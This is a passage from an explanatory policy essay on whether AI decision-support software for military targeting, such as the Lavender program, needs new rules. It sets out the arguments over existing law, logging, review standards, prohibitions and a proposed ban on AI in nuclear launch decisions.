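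The autonomous-weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A growing number of states and campaign groups want autonomous weapons regulated or banned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Even a strong treaty might not affect a program like Lavender, because an officer approves each name. It could even increase the use of decision support, if states kept a person approving targets to stay outside the ban.

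### Whether decision support needs new rules

Some officials and lawyers think existing law and the chain of command are enough. The duties to verify targets and avoid excessive civilian harm apply whatever technology is used, and Pouw and Pijpers consider this flexibility a strength of the law. A commander can't escape these duties by blaming a program. Specific rules for software can become outdated within a year, and slow approval can leave troops with worse tools than their opponents. In many past disasters, including the Kabul strike, people failed to follow good practice and no AI was involved.

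This view is persuasive about what the law requires, but less so about enforcement. The "everything feasible" standard doesn't specify how many minutes a staff must spend on a target or which duplicates it must remove. If no one records what the software displayed, investigators may be unable to determine whether a commander relied on it reasonably. Supporters of existing law should therefore have little objection to better logs, which add no new limits on targeting.

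Rosen and Anderson-Samways want specific standards for decision support because the software shapes a decision before the human sees it. It is difficult to decide which programs the standards should cover, since weather forecasts and maps also inform strikes. One workable option would be to cover software that nominates or ranks targets, or estimates civilian harm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose a review of every AI-generated target at each stage. For 1,000 targets, four stages and ten minutes per review, this would take 667 hours of work, or about 33 hours for a staff of 20 working without a break. The military would have to assign more people, prepare targets earlier or strike fewer of them. Some supporters of the review might welcome a slower pace of strikes, but commanders under attack would have good reason to want exceptions.

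Others want to forbid certain uses. Human Rights Watch has called for national prohibitions and an international treaty on autonomous weapons, and its objection to scoring people by their resemblance to militants could support a ban on that practice too. A prohibition is easier to understand than a standard of "appropriate" judgement, and a commander in a hurry can't gradually weaken it. But it is hard to verify, since the same code can score people for arrest, surveillance or attack. Opponents also argue that only law-abiding states would comply.

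The proposed nuclear ban has had support from both parties in Congress, but the Senate committee's text would only forbid letting software decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that it leaves out a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to forbid AI in nuclear targeting. Under the committee's version, a president would still have to make the launch decision, but software could choose the targets.
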